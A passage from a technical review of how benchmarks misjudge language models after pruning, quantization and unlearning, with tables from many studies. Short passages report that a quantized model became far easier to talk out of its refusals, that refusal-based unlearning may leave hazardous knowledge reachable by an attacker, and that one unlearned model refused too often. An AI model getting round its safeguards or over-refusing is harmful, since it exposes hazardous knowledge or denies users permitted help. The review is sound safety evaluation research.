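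MMLU can also make a pruned model look worse than it is. After retraining on Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers, the same pruned Llama scored 24.2% on MMLU, no better than guessing, but solved 25.2% of the GSM8K problems. In a second run, which replaced the Alpaca answers with the original model's answers to the same prompts, the pruned model scored 65.7% on MMLU. About 50,000 general instructions could hardly have taught it 57 academic subjects. It probably still had most of the knowledge after the first run but had lost the ability to match an answer to its letter.

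### Summaries

Pruning can also damage summarization, which we would not expect if it mainly damaged chains of reasoning. Removing single layers mostly left XSUM summarization scores stable, but when Shrestha and colleagues removed a quarter of the layers, the results varied much more, even after retraining. Gemma kept 76% to 88% of its score, Qwen kept 59% to 86%, and Mistral kept 4% to 11%. Llama kept 3% to 86%, depending on which layers they removed and what data they used for retraining.

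Pruning can even damage summarization severely while leaving arithmetic mostly intact. With just two layers removed near the end of the stack, Llama kept 87% of its GSM8K score but only 4% of its XSUM score. Those two layers probably didn't hold all of its ability to understand a news article. With eight layers removed from the same end, retraining on Alpaca brought XSUM back to 64%, whereas another training set left it at 3%. The pruned model may simply be failing to stop. Graders usually compare an XSUM summary with a one-sentence reference, so extra text lowers the score even when the first sentence is good. A GSM8K grader that only looks for the final number may not penalise extra text. Without examples of the failed summaries, this explanation remains a guess.

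### Format and subject change together

The science questions in ARC-Challenge allow a rough comparison of test formats on the same subject. When Von Rad and colleagues used the ordinary multiple choice format, LLaMA-3.1-8B fell from 53.5 to 45.0 under Wanda at 50% sparsity, a retention of 70% after correcting for guessing. In *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models*, Sheth, Lin and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3-8B-Instruct reason in writing before giving a letter. Its score fell from 81.1 to 8.5 under Wanda at the same sparsity.

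A model that ended every answer with a random letter would score about 25. The score was 8.5, so most of the answers probably had no letter the grader could find. The written version of the test therefore showed a general breakdown in writing that the multiple choice version had largely missed.

This comparison is weak evidence because the models, sample texts and graders differ, and the scores in the second study are erratic. Llama did better on GSM8K with 20% of its weights removed than with 10%, and Mistral's ARC-Challenge score rose from 34.9 to 44.7 as sparsity went from 20% to 50%. Sheth and colleagues also found that at 20% sparsity, Llama fell from 81.1 to 43.9 on ARC-Challenge but only from 79.5 to 72.1 on GSM8K. So arithmetic isn't always the first ability to decline when both tests require written reasoning.

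Most benchmark comparisons of pruned models lack such a control, so a gap between MMLU and GSM8K could come from the format, the subject or both. NQ-Open helps separate the two a little because it tests recall with written answers, but its questions differ from MMLU's. The missing test would pose the same reasoning problems in both formats, using problems that the original model solves well above chance in each.

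## Benchmark comparisons of quantized models

Rounding a model's weights often leaves both its multiple choice and its written scores intact, so quantization is a useful check on how general the gap between them is. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse*, rounded the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with GPTQ and ran MMLU and GSM8K at each precision:

| Bits per weight | MMLU | MMLU retention, corrected | GSM8K | GSM8K retention |
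|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 (original) | 63.4 | | 56.8 | |
| 4 | 61.4 | 95% | 51.3 | 90% |
| 3 | 49.1 | 63% | 10.2 | 18% |
| 2 | 24.2 | about 0% | 1.0 | 2% |

The gap is small at 4 bits and disappears at 2 bits, where the MMLU score is no better than guessing. Only the 3-bit version resembles the pruned models, but a developer would have been much more likely to notice its 14-point drop on MMLU than the pruned Mistral's small loss.

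### How rounding error enters a model

The usual kind of quantization replaces each number with the nearest of a set of evenly spaced values. With $b$ bits, the spacing for a group of numbers $X$ is

$$s = \frac{\max(X) - \min(X)}{2^b - 1}$$

If the weights in a group run from −0.15 to 0.15, the spacing between representable values is about 0.001 at 8 bits, 0.02 at 4 bits, 0.04 at 3 bits and 0.1 at 2 bits. Rounding to the nearest value moves each weight by at most half the spacing. Developers often set a separate spacing for each group of 128 weights, so that one unusually large weight affects only its own group.

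The developer rounds the weights once, so their errors stay fixed. Activations are harder to round because the model must round new ones for each token, and a few are far larger than the rest. Suppose a token's activations lie between −1 and 1 except for one that reaches 59. At 8 bits, the available values are 0.24 apart, which still separates most of the ordinary activations. At 4 bits, they are 4 apart, and nearly all the ordinary activations round to the same number. Methods such as QuaRot and FlatQuant therefore transform the activations before rounding to spread out the large values.

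A developer can also round the values in the cache, which holds the attention layers' results for earlier tokens so that the model doesn't have to recompute them. The model reads from the cache to generate every later token, so an error there can affect the rest of the answer.

The damage depends on the quantization method as well as the number of bits. In *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025) used two methods to store the cache of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model in 4 bits. The model solved 91.4% of GSM8K with one method, the same as before quantization, but only 0.7% with the other, QuaRot. The researchers traced QuaRot's failure to huge values in the bias terms, which are constants that some layers add to their output. The successful method rounded the numbers before adding the bias.

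Errors also pass from one layer to the next. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models*, a later paper from the same group as the 2-bit experiment, describe this with a simple recurrence. If $R_l$ is the error that enters layer $l$, measured as the squared error divided by the squared size of the original vector, then

$$R_{l+1} \approx G_l R_l + Q_l$$

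where $Q_l$ is the new error from rounding that layer and $G_l$ is the factor by which the layer magnifies or shrinks the error it receives. Suppose each of 36 layers adds 0.001. If every $G_l$ is 1, the final error is 0.036. If every $G_l$ is 1.1, it is 0.30.

In Qwen3 models with 3-bit weights, error inherited from earlier layers exceeded new error at every depth. The smaller models magnified the inherited error in their middle layers, while the larger ones mostly passed it on unchanged or shrank it slightly. Benchmark scores fit this pattern, with average chance-corrected retention at 4-bit weights rising from 71% in the 0.6-billion-parameter model to 98% in the 14-billion-parameter model. With 8-bit weights, all five models retained their full scores.

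The size of the error also depends on the text. Zhou and colleagues found that, with the same 3-bit weights, the new errors were larger relative to the signal on GSM8K than on HellaSwag or Wikipedia text, mainly because the rounding errors lined up more closely with the activations that GSM8K text produces. They measured this while the models read existing text, so neither generation nor grading can explain the difference. Rounding may affect arithmetic text more, although they didn't work out how much this lowers accuracy.

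Their benchmark scores don't show that reasoning always declines first. Among 25 models with 3-bit weights, 10 kept more of their score on reasoning tests than on knowledge tests. All 25 kept the most on common-sense tests, which are all multiple choice. The other two groups mix formats. The knowledge group averages MMLU, which is multiple choice, with TriviaQA, which needs written answers. The reasoning group averages GSM8K, which also needs written answers, with three multiple choice tests.

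### Demoted answers at 4 bits, lost answers at 2

In their earlier paper, Zhou and colleagues studied what changes between 4 bits and 2 using prompts such as "The capital of France is", where the next token should be the answer. At 4 bits, the correct answer usually slipped down the ranking but stayed near the top, often among the first five tokens. At 2 bits, it fell to a rank in the thousands, and the model tended to produce common tokens such as "the" or a full stop. The researchers call the milder failure signal degradation and the severe one computation collapse.

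They then copied activations from the original model into the rounded ones. At 4 bits, correcting the early layers at the last token of the subject ("France" in the example) made the right answer much more probable, so the later layers could still use a good signal. At 2 bits, the same correction had little effect. Rounding the first two of Llama's 32 layers to 2 bits and leaving the rest untouched was enough to lose 58% of the facts that had survived 4-bit rounding.

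This explains the pattern in the MMLU and GSM8K scores fairly well. At 4 bits, as in the pruned models that Wen and colleagues tested, a correct answer that the model no longer ranks first overall can still rank above the other listed options. Once the model's computation has collapsed, listing the options no longer helps, and both scores fall to the level of guessing.

Four-bit rounding reduced written recall more than it reduced MMLU scores. Of the 7,777 facts that the original Llama completed correctly, the 4-bit version missed 2,116, or 27%, while its MMLU score fell by only 2 points. The share of facts lost was about 12% for Qwen3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The recall prompts need only the next token, so errors can't have compounded over a long answer. The comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat, because the 27% leaves out any facts that only the rounded model got right, and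 the two tests cover different facts.

Zhou and colleagues recovered 75% of the facts Llama had lost by keeping the first two layers at 8 bits and amplifying the output of the model's most confident layer. Some of the losses were probably so marginal that almost any change would have reversed them, since switching from GPTQ to AWQ, another 4-bit method, recovered 28%. Neither this repair nor a more elaborate method of compensating for rounding errors worked at 2 bits.

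### Easy written tests can hide damage too

Much of the loss in the pruned Qwen-2.5-7B did not show up on GSM8K, and experiments by Liu and colleagues show that damage from rounding can go undetected there too. They tested seven reasoning models, six of them trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1 and one, QwQ-32B, trained mainly by reinforcement learning. The models could write up to 32,768 tokens per answer. The table shows how much the average score on five benchmarks changed, as a range across the seven models, using whichever method worked best for each model.

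| Rounded parts | Bits | Change in average score, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, activations and cache | 8 | +0.4 to +1.2 |
| Cache only | 4 | −1.7 to +1.6 |
| Weights only | 4 | −2.6 to +0.6 |
| Weights only | 3 | −13.4 to −1.7 |
| Weights, activations and cache | 4 | −10.4 to −0.8 |

Picking the best method after seeing the scores inflates the rounded models' scores, which is probably why the 8-bit models appear to improve. The results are still good evidence that 8-bit rounding can be harmless for long reasoning. With a 4-bit cache, the larger models also lost almost no accuracy, even though the models wrote more than 10,000 tokens on the hardest problems. If small errors always compounded over a long answer, accuracy should have dropped noticeably. Either the rounding rarely changed a token that mattered, or the models corrected the resulting mistakes.

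The averages hide large differences between tests. AIME-120 has 120 problems from a difficult American mathematics competition, and LiveCodeBench tests programming. The models reasoned in writing before answering GPQA-Diamond's questions. FlatQuant and MXFP4 in the table both round the weights, activations and cache to 4 bits.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME-120 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond |
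|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 32B, original | 94.4 | 96.4 | 61.7 | 54.9 | 65.2 |
| Qwen 32B, FlatQuant | 94.4 | 95.0 | 57.5 | 54.9 | 59.1 |
| Qwen 32B, MXFP4 | 93.3 | 93.2 | 35.8 | 33.6 | 55.6 |
| Llama 70B, original | 94.1 | 96.0 | 59.2 | 54.5 | 66.7 |
| Llama 70B, GPTQ, 4-bit weights only | 94.1 | 95.2 | 47.5 | 51.1 | 66.2 |
| Llama 70B, MXFP4 | 89.5 | 66.4 | 6.7 | 11.9 | 39.4 |

Liu and colleagues illustrate the effect of difficulty with the 32B model under FlatQuant, which lost 4.17 points on AIME-120, 1.40 on MATH-500 and none on GSM8K. The example is weak because 4.17 points is only five problems. Rounding the 7B model to 8 bits raised its AIME score by 5.8 points with one method and lowered it by 5.0 with another, so a change of this size could be noise. The same quantized 32B model also lost the most on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple choice test.

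The MXFP4 rows are much better evidence. MXFP4 is a 4-bit number format in which each block of 32 values shares a scale. The 32B model kept 99% of its GSM8K score but 58% of its AIME score, a difference of 31 problems. The 70B model kept 95% of its GSM8K score and 11% of its AIME score. GSM8K requires several written steps, yet a developer relying on it would have approved both models. The original models solve 94% of GSM8K problems, probably with plenty of room for error, so moderate damage changes few answers.

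GPQA-Diamond exposed the damage to the 70B model. After correction for guessing, retention was 35%, compared with 95% on GSM8K. In this case, a hard multiple choice test with written reasoning was much more informative than an easy test with open answers.

As with the pruned models, difficulty and length are hard to separate. Mild damage doesn't seem to lengthen answers, since models that lost little accuracy wrote about as much as the originals. Severely rounded models, especially small ones, tended to write more. Making the models think for longer generally improved accuracy, but it helped the rounded models less.

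Liu and colleagues also conclude that models trained by reinforcement learning are more fragile than distilled ones. With 3-bit AWQ weights, QwQ-32B lost 15 points on AIME-120, compared with about 10 for the distilled 32B model. With 3-bit GPTQ weights, however, QwQ-32B lost only 0.8 points and the distilled model lost 4.2, so the conclusion depends on the quantization method.

### Unchanged MMLU scores

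The comparison by von Rad and colleagues provides the clearest case of MMLU hiding a loss from quantization in ordinary instruction-tuned models. GPTQ and AWQ quantize only the weights, to 4 bits, while SmoothQuant quantizes both weights and activations to 8 bits.

| Model and method | MMLU | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, original | 61.4 | 76.8 | 30.2 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, GPTQ | 61.4 | 71.6 | 19.8 |
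| LLaMA-3.1-8B, AWQ | 61.2 | 73.3 | 22.0 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, SmoothQuant | 58.8 | 73.1 | 24.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, original | 71.8 | 86.7 | 75.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, GPTQ | 70.8 | 86.6 | 72.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B, original | 65.5 | 79.0 | 67.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B, GPTQ | 63.1 | 74.5 | 60.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B, AWQ | 63.9 | 76.4 | 47.8 |

Quantizing LLaMA with GPTQ didn't change its MMLU score, but its MATH-500 score fell by a third. The 95% confidence intervals for MATH-500 before and after quantization don't overlap. Qwen-2.5-7B barely changed on any of the three tests, but the smaller Qwen model lost 20 points on MATH-500 with AWQ and less than 3 points on each of the other two.

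The multiple choice format can't be the only reason MMLU didn't show LLaMA's loss, because scores on other multiple choice tests did fall. With GPTQ, the score on Global-MMLU-Lite fell from 56.0 to 49.3, and the score on BBQ, a test of social bias, fell from 79.2 to 72.9. The score on the English part of Global-MMLU-Lite also fell, from 69.8 to 62.8, so testing in other languages doesn't fully explain the drop.

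The size of the MATH-500 loss is less certain than its confidence interval implies. Li, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Quantization Meets Reasoning*, also quantized the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B with GPTQ, but its score on MATH, the larger collection from which MATH-500 is drawn, fell only from 50.7 to 46.0. The model kept 91% of its original score, compared with 66% in the other study. The other study also started from a much lower score, 30.2, which suggests that its prompts or grading lost the model many correct answers even before quantization.

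Li and colleagues had first trained both the original and the rounded models to write solutions in a fixed step-by-step layout. This makes formatting failures less likely, but training the rounded model on worked math problems may also have repaired some real damage. The two studies also have different results for 8-bit rounding. With SmoothQuant, Llama lost 0.5 points on MATH in one study and 6.2 points on MATH-500 in the other.

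Written mathematics tests can also miss quantization damage that shows up on multiple choice benchmarks. Von Rad and colleagues also tried their mathematics and science sample with AWQ, which uses sample text to decide which weights to protect. Qwen-2.5-7B then scored 73.8 on MATH-500 and 84.5 on GSM8K, close to the original, but its HellaSwag score dropped from 80.4 to 54.7 and its ARC-Challenge score from 55.3 to 42.5.

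These scores can't replace checking how a model behaves. The GPTQ version of LLaMA with the unchanged MMLU score also seemed much easier to talk out of its refusals, as its score for resisting such attempts fell from 87 to 37. This result needs checking by hand, because the program that judged the replies agreed with human reviewers on only 8 of 13 sampled cases.

### Difficulty and types of error

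Li and colleagues tested seven Llama and Qwen models with between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters on three levels of mathematics. Averaged over the models and three quantization methods, accuracy fell by 7% of its original value on GSM8K and by 15% on MATH. The smallest models account for much of this loss. For the two largest, storing the weights in 4 bits reduced accuracy by about 1% on GSM8K and 6% on MATH. SmoothQuant at 8 bits reduced accuracy on MATH by less than 1% for every model.

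The relative losses on AIME are large but rest on very few problems. Llama-3.2-1B lost 100% of its score under all three methods, but it had solved only three of the 90 problems before quantization. Llama-3.1-8B fell from nine solved problems to one under AWQ, which is harder to dismiss. The same model kept 99% of its GSM8K score.

Li and colleagues had five language models find and classify the first error in each failed solution, and human reviewers handled the cases where these models didn't agree enough. When the original models failed, 60% of the first errors were conceptual, meaning the model misunderstood the problem or the theory behind it. Another 13% were execution errors, such as a wrong calculation, and 13% were method errors, such as a misused formula. Execution and method errors made up a larger share among the problems that only the quantized models failed. They conclude that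 quantization mainly harms the ability to carry out procedures.

The comparison alone can't support that conclusion, because the two groups contain different problems. Those in the first group were too hard for the original model, so we would expect misunderstandings. The original model solved the problems in the second group, so it had evidently understood them, and any small disturbance, including random sampling, would tend to cause slips rather than misunderstandings. A better control would take problems that the original model solves in one sampled attempt and fails in another, and classify the errors in the failed attempts.

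Their repair experiment shows that the first wrong step is at least a useful place to intervene. They cut off each faulty solution where the first error appeared, had larger models finish it correctly, and trained the rounded model to prefer the corrected version. As few as 332 examples and several minutes of training on one chip brought models with 4-bit weights back towards their original accuracy. Two 3-billion-parameter models averaged 37% on MATH-500 after this training, compared with 32% after training on the same number of randomly chosen mathematics examples. MMLU scores differed on average by less than a tenth of a point between the two kinds of training, so MMLU would not have helped in choosing between them.

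## Tests of models after unlearning

Unlearning is meant to remove one subject from a model and preserve everything else, whereas pruning and quantization are meant to leave every score unchanged. Developers usually check both the removal and the preservation with multiple choice tests, using WMDP for the hazardous knowledge and MMLU for the rest. MMLU can hide damage after unlearning just as it does after pruning. On WMDP, damage can look like success, because developers hope to see the score fall to 25%, the level of random guessing, and a model that can no longer write a sensible sentence about biology also scores about 25%.

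### How unlearning methods change a model

Most unlearning methods, including CUT from the WMDP paper, train a model on two sets of text. The forget set covers the subject to remove, and the retain set, usually general text, is text on which the model's behaviour should stay the same. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2027) sorts twelve methods into three families by how they treat the forget set.

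Gradient-based methods lower the probability that the model gives to the forget text. The plainest version, gradient ascent, has no stopping point and often ruins the model. Negative preference optimization (NPO) adds a brake. Let $r$ be the probability that the altered model gives to a forget text, divided by the probability that the original model gave it. The NPO loss then simplifies to

$$\ell = \frac{2}{\beta}\log(1 + r^\beta)$$

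and its downward pressure on the text's log-probability is $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$. This pressure starts at 1 and shrinks towards 0 as the text becomes less likely. The constant $\beta$ decides how soon. Once the model has halved the probability of every token in a 100-token text, the pressure is down to 0.2% of its starting value with $\beta = 0.1$, but still at 67% with $\beta = 0.01$. Fan and colleagues searched for the best setting between these two values.

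Representation methods change the vectors inside the model. RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), which is closely related to the CUT method, pushes a middle layer's vectors for text on the subject to be forgotten towards a random vector, so that later layers receive no useful information. Refusal methods train the model to answer questions about the subject with a phrase such as "I don't know".

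### Twelve methods on one model

Fan and colleagues applied all twelve methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using biosecurity text as the forget set, and compared multiple-choice accuracy on WMDP with the quality of written answers. They used a classifier to calculate an entailment score, the share of written answers that implied the reference answer. Successful unlearning should lower this score. Each prompt began with two examples of the answer format to reduce failures caused only by formatting.

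| Method | Family | Entailment score |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | | 0.70 |
| GradDiff | gradient-based | 0.03 |
| NPO | gradient-based | 0.02 |
| SimNPO, NPO+SAM, NPO+IRM | gradient-based | 0.00 each |
| RMU | representation | 0.16 |
| RR | representation | 0.18 |
| RMU+LAT | representation | 0.21 |
| TAR | representation | 0.00 |
| ELM | refusal | 0.38 |
| DPO | refusal | 0.24 |
| IDK+AP | refusal | 0.07 |

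The choice of judge made little difference. When GPT-4o-mini replaced the classifier, NPO scored 0.01, RMU 0.12 and ELM 0.31.

On WMDP itself, the NPO model got 28% right and the RMU model 27%, so multiple choice accuracy doesn't distinguish them. Their entailment scores differ by a factor of eight, but NPO's lower score doesn't show that it removed more knowledge. On one question about virus genomes, both altered models chose D instead of the correct B. When prompted for a written answer, the NPO model repeated "@nate", and the RMU model wrote "it is not the way it is added by someone". Neither text implies the right answer, and a working model that only lacked the knowledge wouldn't write either of them. The original model's written answer to this question begins with the letter B, so the prompt evidently still listed the options, but this didn't help the altered models.

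Fan and colleagues compared the logits of the four option letters with those of the tokens that each model ranked highest. NPO had lowered the logits of all four letters to similar values, far below those of tokens that belong to malformed text. Lowering all four by the same amount would not change which letter ranked highest, so accuracy must have fallen because the gaps between the letters had nearly closed. RMU left the logits closer to the original model's but changed the order of the letters.

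*SHRED* (Hu, Rostami and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how a model that never learned a fact differs from models altered to forget it. The example uses TOFU, a benchmark in which researchers teach a model details about fictional authors and then try to remove those details. Asked for one author's birth date, a model that had never seen it made up a different date. A model altered with GradDiff repeated a Cyrillic token about sixty times, and one altered with DPO wrote that it couldn't provide the information. All three answers would get an entailment score of zero, although only the made-up date comes from a model that lacks the fact and can still write.

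Letter scoring cannot record a refusal. A model that has learned to write "I don't know" still ranks the four letters and may well rank the right one first. Refusal methods left WMDP accuracy higher than the other methods did, and Fan and colleagues consider it short-sighted to dismiss them for that reason. But the higher accuracy matters for hazardous knowledge, because it suggests that the model still holds the knowledge and that an attacker who gets past the refusal might reach it. The written answers therefore make it look as if the method removed more than it did.

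Damage done after unlearning can also improve a forgetting score. On MUSE Books, which tests knowledge of the Harry Potter novels, rounding an RMU model's weights to 4 bits lowered its score on the forgotten material from 24.4 to 8.2. But its score on material it should have kept also fell, from 59.6 to 25.8. Much of the apparent forgetting was therefore probably general damage from rounding.

### MMLU and written arithmetic

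Fan and colleagues report that NPO keeps about as much multiple choice ability as representation methods do but loses far more writing ability. For Llama, the MMLU scores don't support the claim about multiple choice. The NPO model scored 46% and the RMU model 60%, which are 21 and 35 points above the 25% expected from guessing. A developer who compared the two on MMLU alone would have noticed that NPO had done serious harm.

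Their test of Qwen2.5-14B is much better evidence:

| Test | Format | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP | choice | 36% | 32% |
| WMDP, entailment score | written | 28% | 34% |
| MMLU | choice | 72% | 76% |
| MathQA | choice | 51% | 53% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | written | 14% | 45% |
| GSM8K | written | 0% | 90% |

Here the two models score similarly on every multiple choice test and on hazardous knowledge, but the NPO model solves none of the GSM8K problems. The subject matter probably doesn't explain this, because MathQA also tests mathematics and the models differ by only 2 points on it. However, MathQA isn't a sensitive test. When Song and colleagues removed single layers from Llama, MathQA accuracy fell by about 6 points at most.

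The NPO model could still write to some extent, since 28% of its written WMDP answers implied the correct one. The prompts included two examples of the format, which may have helped. By these measures, the model had lost all its arithmetic ability but kept some of the knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove. Without samples of its GSM8K solutions, we can't tell whether it calculated wrongly, broke down partway through or failed to state a number that the grader could find.

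NPO penalises the forget text as a whole, which may be why removing virology damages arithmetic. Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion (2026), in *Learning What to Forget*, point out that such text is largely function words, punctuation and ordinary phrases. A model needs these for everything it writes, and making them less likely removes no hazardous knowledge. A test by Hu and colleagues supports this, although it used a different training objective. Their method lowers the probability of selected tokens in each forget text and leaves the model's predictions for the rest unchanged. Selecting the least predictable 50% to 75% of tokens balanced forgetting and general ability better than selecting every token.

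MMLU can also hide a method's advantage. In the Llama experiment, DPO's MMLU score was not clearly better than those of the gradient-based methods, but its GSM8K and IFEval scores stayed comparable to the original model's. GSM8K isn't an independent test of NPO+IRM, because that method used GSM8K problems in its unlearning procedure.

### Repetition and response quality

Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, advise against using MMLU to test what a model can still do after unlearning. They argue that it favours models that no longer write fluently, because the highest-scoring option counts as the answer and the model never has to generate text. They still report MMLU scores, mainly so that readers can compare their results with older ones.

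They add two measures based on the model's answers to AlpacaEval, a set of everyday instructions. One is the entropy of two-word and three-word sequences, which drops when a model repeats itself. For the other, a language model grades the altered and the original model's answers from 1 to 10, and the win rate is

$$\mathrm{WR} = \frac{\text{wins} + 0.5 \times \text{ties}}{\text{wins} + \text{ties} + \text{losses}}$$

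The paper that introduced JensUn tested unlearning methods by removing facts about five historical topics, such as the Cod Wars, from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. JensUn trains the model to answer "No idea", using a loss that changes the model only gently at first. An unchanged model would score 0.5.

| Method | MMLU | Entropy score (higher is less repetitive) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 59.6 | 637 | 0.50 |
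| Gradient ascent | 23.4 | 0 | 0.00 |
| NPO | 57.6 | 447 | 0.27 |
| SimNPO | 57.7 | 101 | 0.10 |
| RMU | 49.6 | 618 | 0.37 |
| JensUn | 57.7 | 625 | 0.48 |

SimNPO and JensUn have the same MMLU score to the decimal, but the SimNPO model mostly repeats itself while the JensUn model writes almost as well as the original. MMLU also ranks some models in the wrong order. RMU lost more on MMLU than any method except gradient ascent, but it wrote better than NPO or SimNPO. JensUn's lead warrants caution because its developers ran the comparison. The mismatch between MMLU and writing quality is more reliable because both are measured on the same altered model.

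A second experiment used a benchmark called RWKU to test Phi-3-mini after removing its knowledge of ten famous people. Gradient ascent lowered the model's MMLU score from 63.4 to 57.2, so it kept 84% of its above-chance score. But its win rate was 0.01, and it correctly answered at most 2% of the questions about people it should have remembered. MMLU hid the damage about as completely as it did for the Mistral model that scored zero on GSM8K.

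NPO did far better on RWKU, with a win rate of 0.48, so it doesn't always ruin a model's writing. The model also forgot less there. It still gave the answer to at least one version of the question for 50% of the items, compared with 79% before unlearning. The harm probably depends on how strongly the developer applies the unlearning as well as on the method.

The entropy score can also miss damage, because it measures only how varied the text is. On RWKU, the DPO model scored 722, slightly above the original model's 708, but its win rate against the original was only 0.20, perhaps because DPO had taught it to refuse too often. The judge compares answers to everyday questions, so even a high win rate wouldn't rule out a loss of multistep arithmetic.

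### Harmless questions near the removed subject

A model can pass both MMLU and a writing test and still fail when a harmless prompt mentions the removed subject. *RA²* (Ling, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Zephyr-7B by placing a WMDP question before an ordinary MMLU question and scoring only the MMLU answer. After unlearning with RMU, the model scored 56.5 on plain MMLU, close to the original's 58.1. With a WMDP question in front, the RMU model scored 29.5 and the original 55.9. After correction for chance, the RMU model retained 95% of the original's score on the plain test and 15% on the combined one.

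In an example from the same experiments, the RMU model answered that chlorophyll makes plants green. When the same question followed a preface that mentioned biosecurity, the model answered "This is a saaaa". RMU redirects the model's vectors whenever text resembles the forget set, and it apparently can't separate a hazardous question from a harmless one nearby. RMU had the best overall balance in Fan and colleagues' comparison, which didn't combine prompts in this way.

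The multiple choice format did not hide the damage here, since it showed a greater loss than written answers did. On 500 of the combined prompts, Ling and colleagues also had the models write their answers and measured the overlap in wording with the correct option. The original model scored 27.9 and the RMU model 18.1, so the RMU model kept 65% of the original's score. Word overlap is a lenient measure, because a wrong answer can share common words with the right one. Still, the multiple choice test revealed damage that ordinary MMLU had missed, because the researchers changed the text before the question.

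The damage a method does can also depend heavily on the experimental set-up. JensUn preserved MMLU scores in its developers' tests, but when Ling and colleagues used it to remove WMDP knowledge from Zephyr, the model's MMLU score fell to 24.0.

### Questions that give away their answers

WMDP scores can also be too high, because a model doesn't always need hazardous knowledge to choose the right option. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology part, WMDP-Bio. When they gave three large models the options without the questions, the models scored 55%, 51% and 50%.

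All three models answered the same 405 of the 1,273 questions correctly. If they had guessed independently, we would expect about 20. O'Brien and colleagues classed these 405 as shortcut questions and kept the other 868 as a robust subset. Some of the 405 may still test knowledge, because a model that knows virology can sometimes see that only one statement in a list is true without needing the question. Removing such questions would make the subset a slightly worse test of knowledge but a better way to detect shortcuts.

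The researchers needed this subset to test models they had trained from scratch. They had used a stricter and a looser filter to remove text related to biological threats from the training data, instead of removing the knowledge after training.

| Model | All questions | Shortcut questions | Robust subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Stricter filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |
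| Looser filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |

The strictly filtered model's score on the full test suggests a fair amount of knowledge about a subject it hardly saw in training. Its score is 5 points lower on the robust subset, but its chance-corrected retention relative to the unfiltered model barely changes, from 54% to 53%. For the looser filter, retention falls from 58% to 49%.

The robust subset also allows shortcuts. The best of the three large models got about 696 questions right without seeing them, so after removing the 405 shared ones, it still got about 291 of the remaining 868 right, or 34%. This matches the filtered models' scores on the same subset, so their 9 or 10 points above guessing may reflect skill at multiple choice more than knowledge of biology.

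O'Brien and colleagues made a cloze version with 1,076 questions, which leaves the options out of the prompt so that models can't compare them. They dropped 197 questions that make no sense without the list, such as those with "Both A and C" among the answers. The filtered models scored at chance on this version. The cloze test checks for knowledge more strictly, but it still involves no writing, so it doesn't measure whether a model can explain what it knows.

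A low score might also mean that the filtered models had seen too few exam-style questions. The researchers tested this by training the unfiltered model and one filtered model on almost 99,000 multiple choice documents. Both gained about 2 points on the robust subset, and the gap between them remained.

Another test distinguishes missing knowledge from a disrupted ability to use it. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then put the abstract containing the answer in the prompt. The filtered models did well, just as a literate person who had never studied the subject would. Models treated with circuit breaking (RR in the table of twelve methods) tended to fail even with the answer in the prompt. A developer may want that for safety, but it means that low WMDP scores can't establish that the knowledge is gone, because these models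 would probably fail whether they had it or not.

### Questions that the forget set doesn't cover

The forget set for unlearning with WMDP is normally a collection of documents that the benchmark's developers released. Hu and colleagues checked whether these documents contain the knowledge that the benchmark's questions test. They searched the documents for words of seven or more letters from each correct answer. They found at least one such word for 92.9% of the biology questions and 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions.

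Most of these matches may be coincidences. Hu and colleagues inspected five of the matched cybersecurity questions and found only one with a real connection to its document. Another, about passwords, matched a document on phone graphics chips because both contained the word "special". From this sample, they estimate that the documents teach the answers to about 10% to 15% of the cybersecurity questions. Five cases are far too few for such an estimate, because one in five is statistically compatible with anything from under 1% to about 70% of the matches, or up to a third of the benchmark. The search could also miss real overlap where an answer consists of short words or abbreviations.

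Even so, the finding affects how to interpret a large drop in the score. Hu and colleagues' own method, SHRED, targets specific content and lowered cybersecurity accuracy by only 3 to 5 points, while RMU lowers it much further. If most answers aren't in the documents, RMU's larger drop must come partly from broader disruption of the subject. Hu and colleagues have an interest in this interpretation, because it makes their method's weak result look better. A developer who wants to remove a whole field would also want unlearning to affect more than what is in the documents. But one of the five questions asks for the output of a short C program that repeatedly shifts and combines numbers. The question doesn't test a fact that the model could forget, so if unlearning makes the model fail it, the model has lost some ability to carry out steps.

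### Knowledge that a direct question misses

A model may fail one question about a fact but correctly answer another about the same fact. Singh and colleagues asked each RWKU question in nine paraphrases, both alone and after three harmless questions with answers, and counted a fact as forgotten only if every attempt failed. Compared with asking once, this raised measured accuracy by 6% to 28%, depending on the unlearning method. Accuracy also rose by 17% for the original model, which suggests that part of the increase comes from having more chances to answer. A model with a 5% chance of guessing correctly on each of 18 independent attempts would appear to know the answer 60% of the time. The strict rule still suits hazardous knowledge, since an attacker can ask repeatedly, but the results need to be compared with those of a model that never learned the facts.

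A model can reveal in its written reasoning what its final answer doesn't. In *Towards Reasoning-Preserving Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) tried to remove facts about particular people from models that process both images and text. They searched each chain of thought for the forgotten fact and had a second model decide whether the text implied it, for example by mentioning Tokyo when the forgotten fact is that the person lives in Japan. The leakage score averages the two results.

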